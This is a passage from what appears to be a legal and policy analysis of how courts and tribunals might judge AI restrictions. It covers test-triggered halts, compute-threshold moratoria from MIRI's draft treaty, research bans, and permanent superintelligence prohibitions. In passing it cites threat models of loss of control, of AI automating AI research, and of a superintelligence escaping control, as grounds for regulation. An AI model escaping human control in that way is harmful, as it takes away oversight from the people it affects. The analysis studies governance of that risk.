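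The law should also limit how long a halt can last without a new decision. Elsewhere in their draft, Scher and colleagues let the head of the international body tighten certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approves it. A state could apply the same rule to halts. An investment tribunal would also be more likely to reject a claim for compensation if a specialised agency had followed a clear procedure, as Canada's did with lindane.

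### A moratorium on large training runs

For superintelligence, Scher and colleagues want to stop companies before a test can find anything. Their treaty would limit the computing used to train a model, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, monitoring and approved methods only |
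| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the international body makes an exception |

A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. The body could exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. People could keep using current models.

To enforce these limits, governments would move most AI chips into monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, anyone could keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The smallest prohibited run is 100 times as large, so it would take about two years on those chips.

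The treaty's upper limit on training is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations by the middle of that year. The treaty would therefore forbid companies to train new models at a scale that has not led to catastrophe. A company could compare this ban with Denmark's vitamin rules, which treated harmless and harmful products alike.

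Scher and colleagues agree that it would be better to limit capabilities directly, but they limit computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They set the limit low because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as many operations today, and a run of that size four years from now would achieve what takes 81 times as many.

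The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Officials could interview researchers and monitor their workplaces. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that without these restrictions, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until they were monitoring ordinary home computers.

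The research ban is the part most likely to fail in court. It restricts the content of research, for which the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires strict justification. The Covenant that the committee monitors does not bind the United States, so American researchers would more likely rely on the constitutional protection of free speech. A government could improve its chances by restricting only experiments that need large amounts of computing, and not theoretical work.

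### Why lesser measures may come too late

A company challenging the moratorium would propose a milder alternative: testing models and halting development if a dangerous ability appears. The state's best answer is that this would not be equally effective. Scher and colleagues provide most of the argument. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a company might discover it only after training the model. Governments would then have to control how people run that model as well as how companies train new ones, which would be more intrusive. If the model could automate AI research, it might also quickly find methods that need far less computing. By then, more AI chips would have spread around the world, and some might be in secret facilities.

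If this is right, tests resemble the "controlled use" of asbestos that Canada proposed to France. They reduce the risk but do not achieve the level of protection the state has chosen.

The drought example shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose the danger is instead a loss of control over AI, with the same damage of 10,000 units. Monitoring still costs 5 units, licensing 20 and a ban 100. The ban still cuts the risk by 95 per cent, but monitoring and licensing now cut it by only 20 per cent each because they usually come too late. Licensing can be ruled out because it costs more than monitoring and cuts the risk no further.

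If *D* is the expected damage without any measure, the net benefit of monitoring is 0.20*D* − 5 and that of the ban is 0.95*D* − 100. The ban is better when 0.75*D* exceeds 95, which means *D* is above about 127 units. If the harm would cause 10,000 units of damage, its probability must be above about 1.3 per cent for the ban to be better. In the original example, where licensing cut the risk by 80 per cent, the ban became the best choice only above about 5.3 per cent.

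Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. At that probability, the ban has a net benefit of 850 units and monitoring 195. The 10 per cent figure is a matter of opinion, so a tribunal might give it little weight. But the calculation shows that someone who thinks lesser measures nearly always fail can support a ban without believing disaster is likely.

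The company can cite MIRI's own draft to dispute the claim that lesser measures fail. If officials can monitor a medium-sized run and pause it when they see something worrying, they could do the same with a larger one. The company could also train the model in stages and test it after each. Scher and colleagues would reply that a larger run is more likely to produce a dangerous ability before anyone notices. Neither side can prove its point without carrying out the larger run.

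The rules on evidence would then favour the state, as they favoured the Commission in the insecticide case. The company would need to specify the stages, the tests and the results that would make it stop, because a vague promise of careful testing would not be enough.

Slower development is another possible alternative. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. This might be less restrictive than a halt that could last decades, but it would also need the co-operation of several governments. A state could argue that the plan isn't reasonably available until other governments agree to it.

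### Lost benefits, vague definitions and foreign competitors

The example's figure of 100 units for the cost of the ban may be far too low. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a ban delayed those cures, many people would die who could have lived. Raising the cost of the ban to 1,000 units would raise the probability at which it becomes the best choice from about 1.3 to 13.3 per cent. Amodei has a financial interest in AI, but he also wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so he is not simply arguing for going as fast as possible.

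Lost benefits matter most at the balancing step. A trade panel that reached this step would probably give great weight to preventing extinction. A national court might look more closely at patients who would lose a particular treatment. MIRI's exceptions for medical and other specialised systems would help the state here, but they would not preserve benefits that only a more capable general model could bring.

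The definitions cause a different difficulty. Scher and colleagues define a superintelligence as an AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could safely test whether a system met this definition. The draft avoids the problem by assuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so a company that trained an oversized weather model would fall under the same rule as one that was trying to build a superintelligence. The computing limit is much clearer, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues also accept that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not include harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

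A single country's measure is hardest to defend on suitability, because if its companies stop and foreign companies continue, the danger may arrive almost as soon. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

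A government could do more than a single company could. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These periods are long enough to be useful, especially if the state has a plan for using them. A state can show that its measure contributes to its aim without solving the whole problem. In *Pfizer*, the court allowed the Council to act against one cause of antibiotic resistance while another continued.

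Foreign competition weakens the case for a national ban. If a fifth of the risk comes from domestic companies and the rest from abroad, the ban cuts the total risk by only 19 per cent, and monitoring cuts it by 4 per cent. The ban is then the best choice above a probability of about 6.3 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent if it covered everyone. It could even increase the danger if the foreign companies were more reckless. Amodei fears that authoritarian governments would build the technology instead.

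In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. A state could cite their statement as evidence that the danger is plausible, but an opponent could cite it as evidence that a national ban would not work.

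### A permanent ban on a capability

A permanent ban on building superintelligence would face all the objections to a moratorium, and would also fail the necessity test because a less restrictive measure would be equally effective. A moratorium with strict conditions for lifting it would give the same protection while the danger lasted, and would stop restricting people if the danger ended.

Even advocates of very strict rules do not usually ask for a permanent ban. MIRI's proposed treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of proven success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a closely monitored international project to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues also quote a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until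 there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

The best argument for a permanent ban is that politicians might lift a moratorium too early, under pressure from companies or military rivals. That danger is real, but the state could reduce it by setting stricter conditions for lifting the moratorium, such as approval by both independent scientists and a large parliamentary majority. A permanent ban also adds only limited protection, because a later parliament can normally repeal it.

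A court that defers heavily to legislators might uphold the ban anyway. EU judges applying the "manifestly inappropriate" standard, for example, might accept that extinction is so serious that almost any restriction is reasonable. The ban would be harder to defend if the state had only a theory of how a superintelligence might escape control and had not studied the alternatives. It would be harder still to defend if it covered a less dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software, which security experts need in order to repair the flaws before criminals exploit them.

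### What a treaty would change

An international treaty would remove some of these objections. States that joined could not complain to one another that the ban was too strict, since they had consented to it. If the treaty covered all the countries able to build advanced AI, it would also make the ban more suitable. In the example, the treaty would lower the probability at which the ban becomes the best choice from 6.3 back to 1.3 per cent.

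The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would work only if the parties could detect cheating. They think this is possible because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, and protects whistleblowers. But they admit that better training methods could make the treaty less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

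Countries outside the treaty would have no such inspections and would lose access to advanced AI chips. Any that belonged to the WTO could challenge the export restrictions, and the parties would have to justify them under the health or security exceptions. Scher and colleagues also envisage that parties could move from sanctions to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. If they used armed force against a non-party, the treaty could not make the attack lawful. They would need another legal basis, such as self-defence or UN Security Council authorisation.

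Companies and researchers could still go to court, because their government's consent does not remove their rights. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could take control of chips under its power to acquire private property for public purposes, which requires it to pay compensation. Compensation would reduce the burden on owners and make a foreign investor's claim less likely to succeed, but it would not help a scientist who objected to the research ban.

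A state that does not want to wait for a treaty could link a national moratorium to negotiations. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to build superintelligence, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Such a pause is easier to defend than an indefinite national ban because it is meant to secure an agreement and ends if negotiations fail. The state would have to show that the negotiations had a realistic chance of success.

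### The measures compared

The table assumes that the state has assessed the danger and recorded its reasons. Without those steps, even a mild measure could fail.

| Measure | Weakest step | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test, with costlier tests only if cheap ones leave doubt | Balancing, if the tests become too expensive for a small company | Stands |
| Ban on a harmful use | Suitability, if the authorities cannot enforce it or the system acts without instructions | Stands |
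| Temporary withdrawal of a model | Necessity, if there is no evidence about that model or no end in sight | Probably stands if it is short |
| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Suitability, because the delay to dangerous capabilities is small | Probably stands |
| Halt triggered by a test result | Necessity, if the trigger is vague | Probably stands if the trigger is precise and the state reviews the halt regularly |
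| National moratorium on large training runs | Suitability, while other countries continue | Uncertain; better prospects if the state links it to negotiations |
| Moratorium on large training runs under a treaty | Necessity of the limits on research | Stands between the parties, but researchers could defeat some of the limits |
| Permanent capability prohibition | Necessity, because a moratorium would protect people equally well | Probably falls, unless the court defers heavily to legislators |
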